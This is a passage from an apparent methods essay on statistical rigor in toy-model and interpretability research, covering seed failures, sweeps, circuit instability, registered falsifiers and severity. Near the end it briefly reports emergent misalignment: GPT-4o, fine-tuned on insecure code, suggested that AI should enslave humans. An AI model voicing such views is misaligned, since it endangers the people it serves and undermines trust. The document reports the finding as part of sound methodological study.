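The researcher can revisit the last four choices without retraining anything. It is especially tempting to revisit which runs count as failed, because there is often a good reason to discard a run. The registered prediction required 16 of the 20 networks, or 80 percent, to follow position. Suppose 14 do, three follow size and three never learn the training lists. If the researcher counts every network, 70 percent follow position and the prediction fails. If they drop the three that never learned, 14 of 17 follow position, which is 82 percent and above the threshold.

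Failed runs can be common. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large to detect made-up answers, using 59 different seeds. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell short of the required level, some scoring close to chance. The average fell between the two groups, where almost no run scored. Choi and colleagues also surveyed the documentation of 300 models that developers had adapted for particular uses, and none of it reported how often training failed. In two cases, the developers stated that they had released the best of three seeds. These models were meant for use rather than toy experiments, but a toy-model paper that reports only its successful runs also omits the failure rate.

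Other researchers report only the best settings in the main text as a matter of policy. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) trained small networks on artificial data such as a moving dot, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each condition, and reported the lowest error. It disclosed this and showed the spread in an appendix, arguing that an average over different settings would not mean much. The best of 50 is a reasonable measure of what a method can do after tuning, but it favours methods with more variable results. If two methods have the same average error, the more variable one will usually have the lower minimum.

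### A sweep of 60 cells

Suppose the researcher wants to test whether training networks on the shortest lists first makes them more likely to follow position. They sweep four learning rates, three widths and five strengths of regularisation, which gives 60 cells. In each cell, they train ten networks on the shortest lists first and ten on lists in random order, then test the difference at the 5 percent level. Suppose also that the order of the lists has no effect.

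On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 cells will be significant anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even five or more significant cells would turn up in about 18 percent of such sweeps.

In practice, the tests are rarely independent, because researchers often reuse the same seeds and test lists in every cell, and networks with similar learning rates tend to behave alike. The expected number of false positives is still three, but correlation makes them more likely to occur together. The table shows this for normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair of cells.

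| Correlation between cells | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 15 |
| 1 | 5% | 60 |

Simmons and colleagues' simulation with two outcomes shows the same pattern on a small scale. Its three tests overlapped, so the false-positive rate was 9.5 percent rather than the 14.3 percent expected from three independent tests.

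Correlation therefore makes a false alarm less likely, but more convincing when it occurs. Fifteen neighbouring cells that all show an effect look like strong evidence, but the effect may come from a single chance fluctuation in the seeds they share. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), which studies an alternative way of training networks, warns that different widths are not independent replications when they reuse the same seeds.

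Picking the best cell also exaggerates the effect. Suppose networks with identical settings vary in how often they follow position, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the means of two groups of ten then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/10), or about 4.5 points. The largest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard errors above the mean. If the true effect is zero in every cell, the best cell will show an average advantage of about 10 points for shortest-first training. If the true effect is 3 points in every cell, the best cell will show about 13.

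Rerunning the best cell on new seeds fixes both problems. The researcher trains 20 networks on seeds not used in the sweep and runs a single test. If there is no real effect, this test has a 5 percent chance of being significant, however many cells the researcher searched. The new estimate is also not inflated, because the researcher did not choose the cell for its results on these seeds. The rerun adds only 20 networks to the sweep's 1,200. Using a stricter threshold of 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, in the original sweep would also keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, but it would miss more real effects and leave the best estimate inflated.

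The researcher must not keep rerunning until something works. If they rerun the five best cells and count any success, the error rate rises to about 23 percent. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI research agent with a similar safeguard, which first measures how much a fixed baseline's results vary between seeds, then reruns the top few configurations on fresh seeds. A researcher who follows this procedure needs a stricter threshold for each rerun.

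### What a search can support

A successful rerun confirms the effect in one cell of the sweep, which is enough to support an existence claim, such as the claim that a network can learn the wrong rule despite a perfect training score. A wide search is a sensible way to look for an example, and if the example holds up on fresh seeds, it does not matter how many cells the researcher tried first. One example also refutes any claim that such failures are impossible.

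The same search cannot show that networks typically learn the wrong rule. The researcher picked the cell because its result was extreme, so it is a poor guide to the others. The rerun would look the same whether the effect was real in two of the 60 cells or in 58. Bell and Kampman recommend multiverse analysis because of a similar distinction between conclusions that hold in general and those that hold only in specific instances.

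Even a complete set of results describes only the settings in the grid. An effect that appears in two of 60 cells would not necessarily appear in 3 percent of networks trained elsewhere, because the researcher did not draw the settings at random from those that people use. Adding more high learning rates to the grid could raise or lower the share.

Claims that a failure is rare need many runs. If a training method failed 5 percent of the time, about one in 20 sets of 59 runs would still contain no failures. A toy-model study with five seeds per condition and no failures therefore provides very little evidence about rare failures.

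### How much conclusions change with the specification

The closest studies measure how much a conclusion changes when researchers make different reasonable choices. They do not count false findings in toy-model alignment research.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to influence their next estimate. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro used an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check, without mentioning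 the specifications that gave other results.

This range is not a false-positive rate, because models may really differ in how they respond to anchors, and the effect may really differ between questions. Of the six choices, only the outlier rule is purely a matter of analysis. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real.

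In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked more directly at analysis choices. The study examined circuits, which are small sets of connections in a network that are supposed to explain a particular behaviour. It used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tested how it completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale preregistered a grid covering seven choices, including how to disable a connection and which metric to use, and took every option from a published implementation.

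The grid had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit under the preregistered rules. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its size and its main location in the network. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the specifications, was that the circuit was mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, was that it was in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections.

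Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27 percent, against 38 percent for random circuits. The analysis therefore does detect some structure, but more than a quarter of pairs still disagree about its location. The study covers only one model and one task. Standardising the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, barely changed the overall rate, so rerunning one specification on fresh seeds would not have revealed the problem.

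Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability in three models and three tasks. They resampled each dataset 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their connections. The average rose to 0.79 with newly generated datasets.

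Changing the analysis settings sometimes had a much larger effect. For one model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found under seven settings with the median circuit across all of them. The lowest overlap was 0.071 for choosing the right name and 0.086 for comparing years, but 0.53 for subject-verb agreement. These circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, so a few borderline connections could change the score considerably. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

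Published interpretability papers do not always test the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten such papers and found that three had a partial sensitivity analysis and none had a test that could have falsified an assumption. They chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the audit does not establish how common the problem is.

A stable result can still be misleading if the researcher compares it with the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The AI equivalent is an explanation found in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one experiment, the researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes on a language model called BERT to distinguish positive from negative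 film reviews. Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random copies.

Random layers still pass on information about the words in a sentence, and a probe can often guess sentiment from the words alone, so beating chance is weak evidence that training produced whatever the probe detects. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. In a similar test on parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random networks.

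Preregistration alone would not have solved this, because a researcher could register the probe, the layer and the test, repeat the experiment on fresh data, and confirm every time that BERT beats guessing. The plan would also need to include random networks.

### How to register a sweep

A registration for the 60-cell experiment might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
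| Grid | The exact values of the four learning rates, three widths and five regularisation strengths; the same ten seeds in every cell, each used once with the shortest lists first and once in random order |
| Failed runs | A run fails if the network scores below 95 percent on the training lists at step 10,000; the main analysis includes failed runs, and a second analysis leaves them out |
| Rule for combining cells | The average difference across all 60 cells, and the number of cells in which shortest-first networks follow position more often |
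| Reserved seeds | Ten new seeds for one test in the cell with the largest difference |
| Reporting | The number of runs, the number of failures and the difference for every cell |

Researchers can follow up on what they find even when the grid is fixed. In a physics task from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on open research problems, agents may add a finer grid to locate a boundary more precisely, but they may not remove cells to hide unfavourable results, and they must disclose any changes. In the number-list study, the researcher could label added cells as exploratory and leave them out of the registered average.

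The rule for combining cells should match the claim. An average or a count suits a claim about what is typical across the grid. The researcher should look at the worst cell for a claim that a training method is safe under every setting tested. An existence claim needs only the best cell and a rerun. Vaccaro likewise suggests registering a set of specifications with a rule for summarising them.

The researcher cannot treat the 60 cells as 60 independent results, because they share seeds. One solution is to swap the "shortest first" and "random order" labels for some of the seeds, making the same swaps in every cell to preserve the correlation between cells, and then recount. Ten seeds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of swaps, including the original labeling. If fewer than 5 percent of the patterns give a count at least as high as the original, the result is significant at the 5 percent level.

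Registering a breakdown of the combined result is also worthwhile. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones (73 percent against 68 percent), but among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often. Mahale had preregistered the pooled comparison and reported it, but added the breakdown because the pooled figure was misleading on its own.

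Exclusion rules can distort results even when researchers fix them in advance. Mahale's rule discarded 78 percent of the specifications that used one metric and 0.3 percent of those that used another, so the second metric supplied about half of the final set instead of a quarter. In the number-list study, training on the shortest lists first might cause more networks to fail. Dropping those networks would hide part of the effect, so the plan includes failed runs in the main analysis and requires a count for every cell.

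The reserved seeds must stay separate from the sweep. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment*, for example, never pools development seeds with confirmation seeds. If the best cell shows a 10-point difference in the sweep and no difference on ten new seeds, pooling the two would give a 5-point effect that comes entirely from selection.

Readers also need some assurance that the researcher did not try the reserved seeds in advance. The researcher could record the chosen cell in an outside registry, then generate the seeds from a public lottery draw held afterwards. The researcher could not then run the confirmation test before registering it, though readers would still need to check that the reported result came from the first run on those seeds.

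A registered sweep still covers only the choices the researcher put in the grid. Mahale's study left out one defensible way of disabling connections because the software did not support it. The number-list plan varies three settings but uses only one task and one metric. Adding a second task would double the number of networks in the sweep to 2,400. Adding a second metric would take almost no extra compute, because the researcher could apply it to the already-trained networks.

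## What a registered falsifier is and what it can test in theoretical work

A researcher who registers a sweep commits to what they will run and how they will count the results, but not to what the results will mean for the theory behind the experiment. Registering a falsifier settles part of that in advance by naming a result that would count against the theory's claim. The falsifier's value depends on how likely that result is if the claim is false, and on how easily the researcher can explain it away.

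### Four kinds of commitment

The researcher with the number lists claims that networks prefer the simpler rule, which here is the one about position. The researcher could commit to four different things before training anything.

| Commitment | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prediction | At least 16 of the 20 networks will follow position | If fewer do, the forecast was wrong, but a weaker form of the claim may survive |
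| Registered falsifier | If most networks follow the largest number, I withdraw the claim | The researcher gives up the claim |
| Stopping rule | If half the networks still fail the training lists after four learning rates, I drop the project | The work ends, with no verdict on the claim |
| Validity gate | I score a network only if it gets 95 percent of the training lists right | A network that fails the gate counts neither for nor against the claim |

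Stopping rules and falsifiers are easy to confuse because both lead researchers to give something up. ARC discards an algorithm once someone finds a plausible story about how it could fail. This is a stopping rule, so counting every discarded algorithm as refuted would overstate what ARC had learned.

### How much survival should raise belief

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have gone worse for the claim if the claim were false. Probabilities make the idea concrete. Suppose someone gives a theory a 30 percent chance of being true, and a true theory would survive the test 90 percent of the time. If a false theory would survive with probability q, then

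belief after survival = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q)

| | Weak test (q = 0.8) | Severe test (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing a false theory (1 − q) | 0.8 lower than certainty, or 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Belief if the theory survives | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Belief if the theory fails | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Surviving the weak test multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Surviving the severe test multiplies them by 4.5, and a theory would have to survive thirteen independent weak tests to match that. Mayo does not assign probabilities to theories, and her measure needs no starting belief, but on her account too, survival means little when q is high.

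A falsifier's wording is not enough to determine q. Suppose the falsifier is "I withdraw the claim if most networks follow the largest number." A transformer produces its answer at the end of the list, so it may follow position merely because the last number is the easiest to reach. The claim about simplicity could then be false and still survive almost every time, even though the falsifier sounds strict.

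Daniël Lakens uses severity to defend preregistration. He accepts that researchers can prevent bias in other ways, but argues that a dated plan lets others judge how capable a test was of falsifying its prediction. Without such a plan, q depends on what the researcher would have done with an unfavourable result, which outsiders cannot see. Maziarz summarises two replies by Mark Rubin. In 2020, Rubin argued that readers need not know whether a decision came before or after the data if the researchers can show their integrity by other means. In 2025, he added that preregistration helps readers judge severity only if researchers may not deviate from the plan.

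Rubin's first reply is stronger for toy models than for psychology, because a sceptic can rerun the experiment with other seeds and settings and see how easily the claim could have failed. The second reply seems too strict. The registered test remains just as severe if a researcher changes the analysis but still reports the registered one, and the problem arises when the new analysis replaces it.

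### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

The main objection to falsifiers is that a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on something other than the theory. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis by itself, and W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the analysis, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If most networks follow the largest number, the researcher can reply that training was too short, or that position is not the simpler rule for this kind of network.

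When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and revise another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan turned out not to exist.

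Even a severe test is weaker when researchers can explain away failures. If they can explain away half of them, a false theory survives 60 percent of the time instead of 20, and a true one survives 95 percent of the time. Survival then raises belief in the theory from 0.3 to only about 0.40.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry explains away one falsifier and concedes another. Henry studied how language models represent concepts such as deception and urgency. In each layer of a model, a researcher can estimate a direction in the internal activity that separates sentences expressing a concept from sentences that do not. This direction rotates from layer to layer before it settles. Henry claimed that a probe works better just after the direction settles than at the layer where the two sets of sentences are furthest apart. To test this, Henry removed each probe's direction from the model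 and measured how much the separation fell. Removing the direction found just after settling reduced the separation more in 341 of 493 comparisons (69 percent), across 29 models and 17 concepts.

Henry's stated falsifier was systematic failure in models whose directions rotate a lot. The cosine used to measure rotation is 1 for no rotation and 0 for a right angle, and it averaged 0.285 across the models. Four models are relevant to this falsifier.

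| Model | Cosine | Comparisons won by the later probe | Henry's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | 0.103 | 1 of 17 | Meets the criterion, but excused |
| gpt2-medium | 0.104 | 1 of 17 | Meets the criterion, but excused |
| pythia-70m | 0.249 | 7 of 17 | Meets the criterion, conceded |
| pythia-160m | 0.421 | 5 of 17 | Too little rotation for the criterion to apply |

Henry excuses the failure in the two GPT-2 models because removing the later direction often increased the separation. This happened for 12 of gpt2's concepts, 10 of gpt2-medium's and none in any other model. Henry concludes that the criterion's assumption about what the measurement means does not hold in these two models. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is nearly the same as the failure itself, since a probe that increases separation can hardly win a comparison based on reducing it. The anomaly also doesn't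 explain all the failures. It was absent for 12 concepts across the two models, and the later probe won only two comparisons in total, so it failed to win on at least 10 of those 12.

Pythia-70m shows no such anomaly, and Henry concedes that it meets the criterion and that there is no independent explanation. The first version of the paper had explained this case away too. Henry also admits to deciding how much rotation counted as a lot after seeing which models failed. A cosine limit of 0.2 would have excluded pythia-70m, while a limit of 0.33 would have included Qwen2.5-14B, which has a cosine of 0.326 and won 6 of 17.

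The falsifier missed a more serious problem. The later probe is always at least as deep as the one it competes with, and probes may work better in deeper layers. An early control for depth seemed to rule this out, because the later probe won 94.5 percent of the time. But Henry had removed directions from several layers for the later probe and from only one for the control. With the numbers matched, the later probe won 263 of 493 comparisons (53 percent), no better than chance. Henry now attributes the original advantage mostly to depth. If depth is the cause, the later probe should usually win in models with a lot of rotation as well, so the falsifier had little chance of exposing this error, however well it tested for others.

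### When a validity gate is legitimate

Validity gates partly answer Duhem and Quine, because a researcher who has already checked that training worked can no longer blame the training.

The gate must not depend on whether the result was favourable. If it discards the same share of favourable and unfavourable results, surviving the severe test still raises belief to 0.66, and the only loss is the discarded data. If the researcher instead declares half of the unfavourable results invalid and reruns the experiment until a valid one appears, a false theory survives a third of the time, and survival raises belief to only 0.55. This could easily happen in toy-model work because experiments are so easy to rerun.

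*From Plato to Aristotle*, which compares how different models represent the same inputs, preregistered a test of a theorem about how many nearest neighbours two models share. The test required estimating one quantity from data, so the researchers first tried their candidate methods on artificial data. Every method failed this check, so they did not run the test, and they published their measurements without presenting them as its outcome. They also found that their rule for classifying trends labelled an artificial rising trend as flat. The real data contained no rising trends, but that prediction remained untested because the rule could not detect one.

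Henry's treatment of another model, gemma-2-2b, suggests a better validity check than the GPT-2 excuse. Henry split the sentences for each concept in half, estimated the direction from each half, and compared the two. The average agreement was between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven other models but only 0.760 in gemma-2-2b, so the method could not reliably find the direction it was supposed to test there. This check does not depend on which probe performs better. Henry recommends running it before applying the method to a new model, although in this study it came after the main results. Henry also kept both Gemma models in the headline figure, although dropping them would have raised the later probe's success rate from 69 to 71 percent.

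If a theory's gates keep failing, the theory remains untested, however sound each gate is. The researcher can limit this with a stopping rule, such as agreeing to report that the method cannot test the claim after three gates have failed.

### Numerical bars and risk thresholds

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds for claims about how a network works. McCann argues that descriptions such as "this head is an induction head" are hard to verify because a reader cannot tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. The study used a transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracked nested brackets. McCann wrote a specification of the transformer's algorithm and compared it with the transformer itself. The same specification then had to describe four more networks trained from different seeds.

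| What must match | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.00019; three of four pass |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Effects of altering one component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Losses from removing one component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

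The original network narrowly missed the first bar and passed the other three, but those three passes were guaranteed. McCann had built the specification from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The last two bars compared measurements with predictions that are mathematically equal to them, apart from small numerical errors. So q was 1 for all three, and passing them was no evidence for the specification. McCann acknowledges this and treats the other four networks as the real test. Those networks failed the bars for weights and component effects by wide margins. While looking for the reason, McCann found that the networks' internal activity matched closely after a rotation of coordinates, which became the paper's main result.

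McCann credits the fixed bars with making these failures hard to reinterpret, but the bars did not prevent changes to the method. McCann originally planned to use attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, to predict the effects of altering a component. These predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five networks, and the best correlation was 0.585. McCann then switched, for a good technical reason, to integrated gradients, whose predictions must match the measurements. This replaced a test the network had failed with one that no network could fail. McCann also dropped the planned type of specification, used a tenth of the planned samples, and replaced a training penalty that would have made the first bar impossible to meet. McCann discloses all of these changes but describes only the last as a deviation from the plan.

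To test whether the bars could catch a false description, McCann also blurred the part of the network that reports bracket depth. The altered network's divergence was nearly a thousand times the original's. This is direct evidence about q, though only for one large and obvious error. Researchers can often build test cases with a known error in toy models, but this is much harder in studies of people.

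*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar requirement for companies that report tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. A report must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, it must also state whether the company registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's example of a good answer, a company tells British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

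Here the claim being tested is that the model is safe enough, and q is the chance that a dangerous model would pass. The standard does not guarantee a low q, because McCaslin and colleagues grade the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Read literally, their rule would also give full credit to a company that stated its conditions and said it had registered nothing. Companies may change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change.

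### Proofs, definitions and counterexamples

A proof or counterexample is valid or invalid regardless of what its author expected, so registration adds nothing to it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, with help from an AI model, posted an explicit formula that contradicts the Jacobian conjecture, which has roots in the 1880s. Several mathematicians verified the formula. Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, used a core idea from ChatGPT to refute a hypothesis that other researchers had proposed at a conference the same year. Neither conjecture needed a registered falsifier, because a precise mathematical statement already determines what would refute it.

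Registration may matter more for the choices a theorist makes before the proof than for the proof itself. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that networks prefer simpler rules. "Simple" could mean that a rule needs few layers, small weights or a short program, and these definitions may rank the rules differently. If the theorist looks at the experiments first and picks the definition that fits, the theorem may be valid, but its agreement with those experiments is weak evidence that it explains them. The theorist could instead register a definition, use it to rank the rules in each of ten new pairs, and only then train networks on them.

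Definitions also change after counterexamples, and Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a classic account of why this can be useful. Euler's formula says that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron. Another is to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it a condition of the theorem. The second response produces a better theorem and shows more clearly why it holds.

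If Euler's followers had promised to withdraw the conjecture at the first counterexample, they would have lost a good theorem. A dated version history suits conjectures better than such a promise because it shows each counterexample and what the author changed in response. Henry's second version, for instance, lists the withdrawn claims and explains why they were withdrawn. If a revised claim has empirical consequences, the author can also test it on new data. *From Plato to Aristotle* formulated two claims after its first experiment on trained networks, disclosed this, and tested both in a second, preregistered experiment.

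### Two conjectures and their refutation conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a conjecture with an exact refutation condition. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. ARC's formal version is about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. If such a circuit has inputs and outputs of 3n bits, 2²ⁿ of its inputs end in n zeros. In a random circuit, about 2ⁿ of those inputs should produce outputs that also end in n zeros, so it would be an outrageous coincidence if none did.

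The conjecture is that whenever this coincidence occurs, there is a reasonably short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. For at least 99 percent of random circuits, the algorithm must also reject every supposed explanation. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that no such algorithm exists.

Refuting ARC's conjecture outright would be extremely hard, because it would also prove that P and NP are different, the most famous open problem in computer science. The conjecture would follow at once if every true statement of the form "no input does this" had a short, checkable proof, a possibility written as NP = coNP. A refutation would therefore rule out NP = coNP, which would in turn prove that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has ruled it out. ARC's conjecture appears to be still open, with no published proof or refutation.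 Its survival is weak evidence that it is true, because it would very probably have survived even if it were false. A refutation that relied on a standard assumption from cryptography would be easier to find and might still persuade most researchers.

McCann's conjecture about rotation is easier to test but less precise. The conjecture is that separately trained networks with the same design compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. McCann lists five predictions, including a test on models with more than 10 billion parameters, and counts three as confirmed by experiments in the same paper. One of the three is that a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, should work in a second model after the right rotation. But in the experiment McCann cites as confirmation, the vectors were not rotated, and they transferred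 badly. That result fits the conjecture but doesn't test whether rotating the vectors would make them work. McCann leaves the test on larger models to future work and sets no threshold for it, unlike with the four bars.

### Carrying a result over to real systems

A theorem about an idealised system may not hold for trained networks, and a finding in a small network may not hold for a large one. The claim that a result carries over is empirical, so researchers can register a falsifier for it even when the result is a theorem.

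*From Plato to Aristotle* shows that a theory's registered predictions can hold in an idealised setting while its conclusion fails in networks that don't meet its assumptions. According to one theorem, two models trained on the same data with different objectives should agree on which inputs are closer together and which are further apart, though not on the exact distances, given an idealised setting and enough data. Before the runs, the researchers predicted that 90 percent of pairs would agree fully on this ordering at about 2³³·⁷⁵ training examples. At 2³⁴ examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed, and all nine main predictions held. The researchers then trained image networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In all 64 pairs, the two networks disagreed even about which inputs were nearest neighbours.

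The nine successes are weak evidence about real networks. The theorem already implied most of the results, so the experiment mainly checked the software and the forecast of how much data the models would need. The 64 disagreements don't refute the theorem, but they count against applying it to networks like these. Another theorem's predictions failed in the opposite direction. The researchers expected networks trained separately with one method to disagree often about nearest neighbours, but at the larger data size all 96 pairs agreed.

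Registration also fixed the tolerance in this second theorem, which implies that, under certain conditions, two training runs will differ by more than some small, unspecified amount. The researchers chose 0.01 and stated that the figure came from their preregistration, not from the theorem. Without that record, they could have chosen a tolerance after seeing how much the runs differed.

A falsifier for the claim that a toy-model result applies to real systems should therefore specify those systems, the measurement, the tolerance and the claim the author would give up. For the number lists, it might read: "If most of 20 pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the same lists, follow the largest number, I will limit my claim to small networks trained from scratch." The small-network finding could still be true if the broader claim failed this test.

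### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

A researcher can also fit a theory to results that are already known, which philosophers call accommodation. Philosophers disagree about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it does. On the strong view, prediction counts for more simply because it came before the result, while weaker views treat it as a sign of something else that supports the theory.

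John Worrall (1985) argued that the credit a theory deserves for fitting data depends on whether the data helped to build it, so a theory that implies an old result without being adjusted to fit it deserves full credit. Patrick Maher (1988) compared two people who each give the results of 99 coin tosses and then forecast the hundredth. One has watched the tosses, and the other predicted all 99 correctly in advance. Most people would trust only the second person's forecast, because the 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

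Maziarz reports Choi's (2024) argument that deviations from registered plans undermine the strong view as a defence of preregistration, while the weaker views still favour it. On Worrall's account, a dated record is useful evidence that the data did not shape the theory, though other evidence could also show this. Maziarz also cites Szollosi and colleagues, who argue that a result's credibility depends on how well the theory explains the phenomenon.

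The date a prediction was recorded probably matters more when the theory could easily have accommodated a different result. If a prediction follows strictly from a theorem with no adjustable parts, a reader can check the derivation and largely ignore the date. A claim like "networks prefer simpler rules" is much more flexible, because the author can adjust what "simpler" means to fit the result, so recording the prediction in advance is more useful.

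*From Plato to Aristotle* explains a result the researchers had already seen, then tests the explanation on new data. A common measure of similarity between vision and language models rises as the language models get larger. In one family of models, this trend disappeared after a correction for chance similarity. The researchers then showed mathematically that the correction can remove the trend when chance similarity grows quickly with model size. Before computing any scores for new models in three other families, they recorded forecasts based on the features of individual models. In one family, the trend fell sharply, as they had predicted. They had predicted a similar fall in another family, but it did not occur because the similarity scores grew faster than the correction. The explanation allows for that outcome, so the failure counts against the forecast more than against the mathematics.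 Without the advance record, readers would have seen two results that fit the explanation and would not have known that one of them contradicted the researchers' forecast.

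## What happened when toy-model researchers registered predictions

Since 2023, researchers studying small models have recorded predictions in forms ranging from percentages in a forum post to files with exact thresholds and falsifiers. Loose records often made it impossible to tell whether a prediction had failed. Many of the strictly recorded predictions failed, and the researchers often based their main claim on what they found instead.

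### Informal forecasts about a maze network

In early 2023, a small team studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Earlier researchers had trained it with cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team studied this behavior using shard theory, which holds that training gives a network several influences on its decisions, each active in different situations, rather than a single goal.

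In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout explained that team members had recorded their predictions throughout to guard against hindsight bias and notice when a result surprised them. TurnTrout promised to publish the results whatever they were, and invited readers to make predictions first. The questions included how the mouse would behave with the cheese placed elsewhere, whether a probe could locate the cheese from activity halfway through the network, and whether the network had one goal, several goals or "something weirder".

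Readers disagreed most about whether the team could steer the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least 75 percent of random mazes, by editing a small share of the network's activations (the numbers it computes while running). One reader gave a 75 percent chance that this was impossible, and another gave 7 percent.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports results that favour the optimist. By changing one activation out of tens of thousands, the team could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot. But this worked reliably only towards the upper right, and the team did not measure how often it worked across mazes, so the forecasts cannot be scored against the 75 percent threshold. Some other questions were unscoreable by design because they asked what the team "will conclude", and one reader answered two of them with "conclude what you want".

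The team's predictions are easier to judge where it named a measurement. Using shard theory, the team predicted that the mouse would be less likely to go for cheese that was far away in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. A regression on 8,000 mazes supported this. The team also predicted that the mouse would be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork in its path was further from the top-right corner, but it was more likely to. The regression was flexible, because the team had picked out three factors by watching videos of the mouse, tried every reasonable way of measuring them, and kept the four measures that helped.

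Recording predictions did not prevent confirmation bias. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and for a while dismissed behavior that fitted neither goal as an exception. TurnTrout also forgot to record a prediction before trying the steering edit that produced the project's most striking result.

### Selected and preregistered questions in emergent misalignment

In February 2025, another team reported that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, the model suggested that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is much larger than a toy model, but the project is a rare chance to compare questions that researchers selected for their headline result with questions they had preregistered.

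The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on the eight selected questions and 5.7 percent of the time on the preregistered ones. Qwen2.5, an open model, did so 4 to 5 percent of the time on each set. The 5.7 percent figure is a better guide to how the retrained GPT-4o answers questions that nobody picked for their striking answers, although the team wrote those questions too, and they are not a random sample of what users ask.

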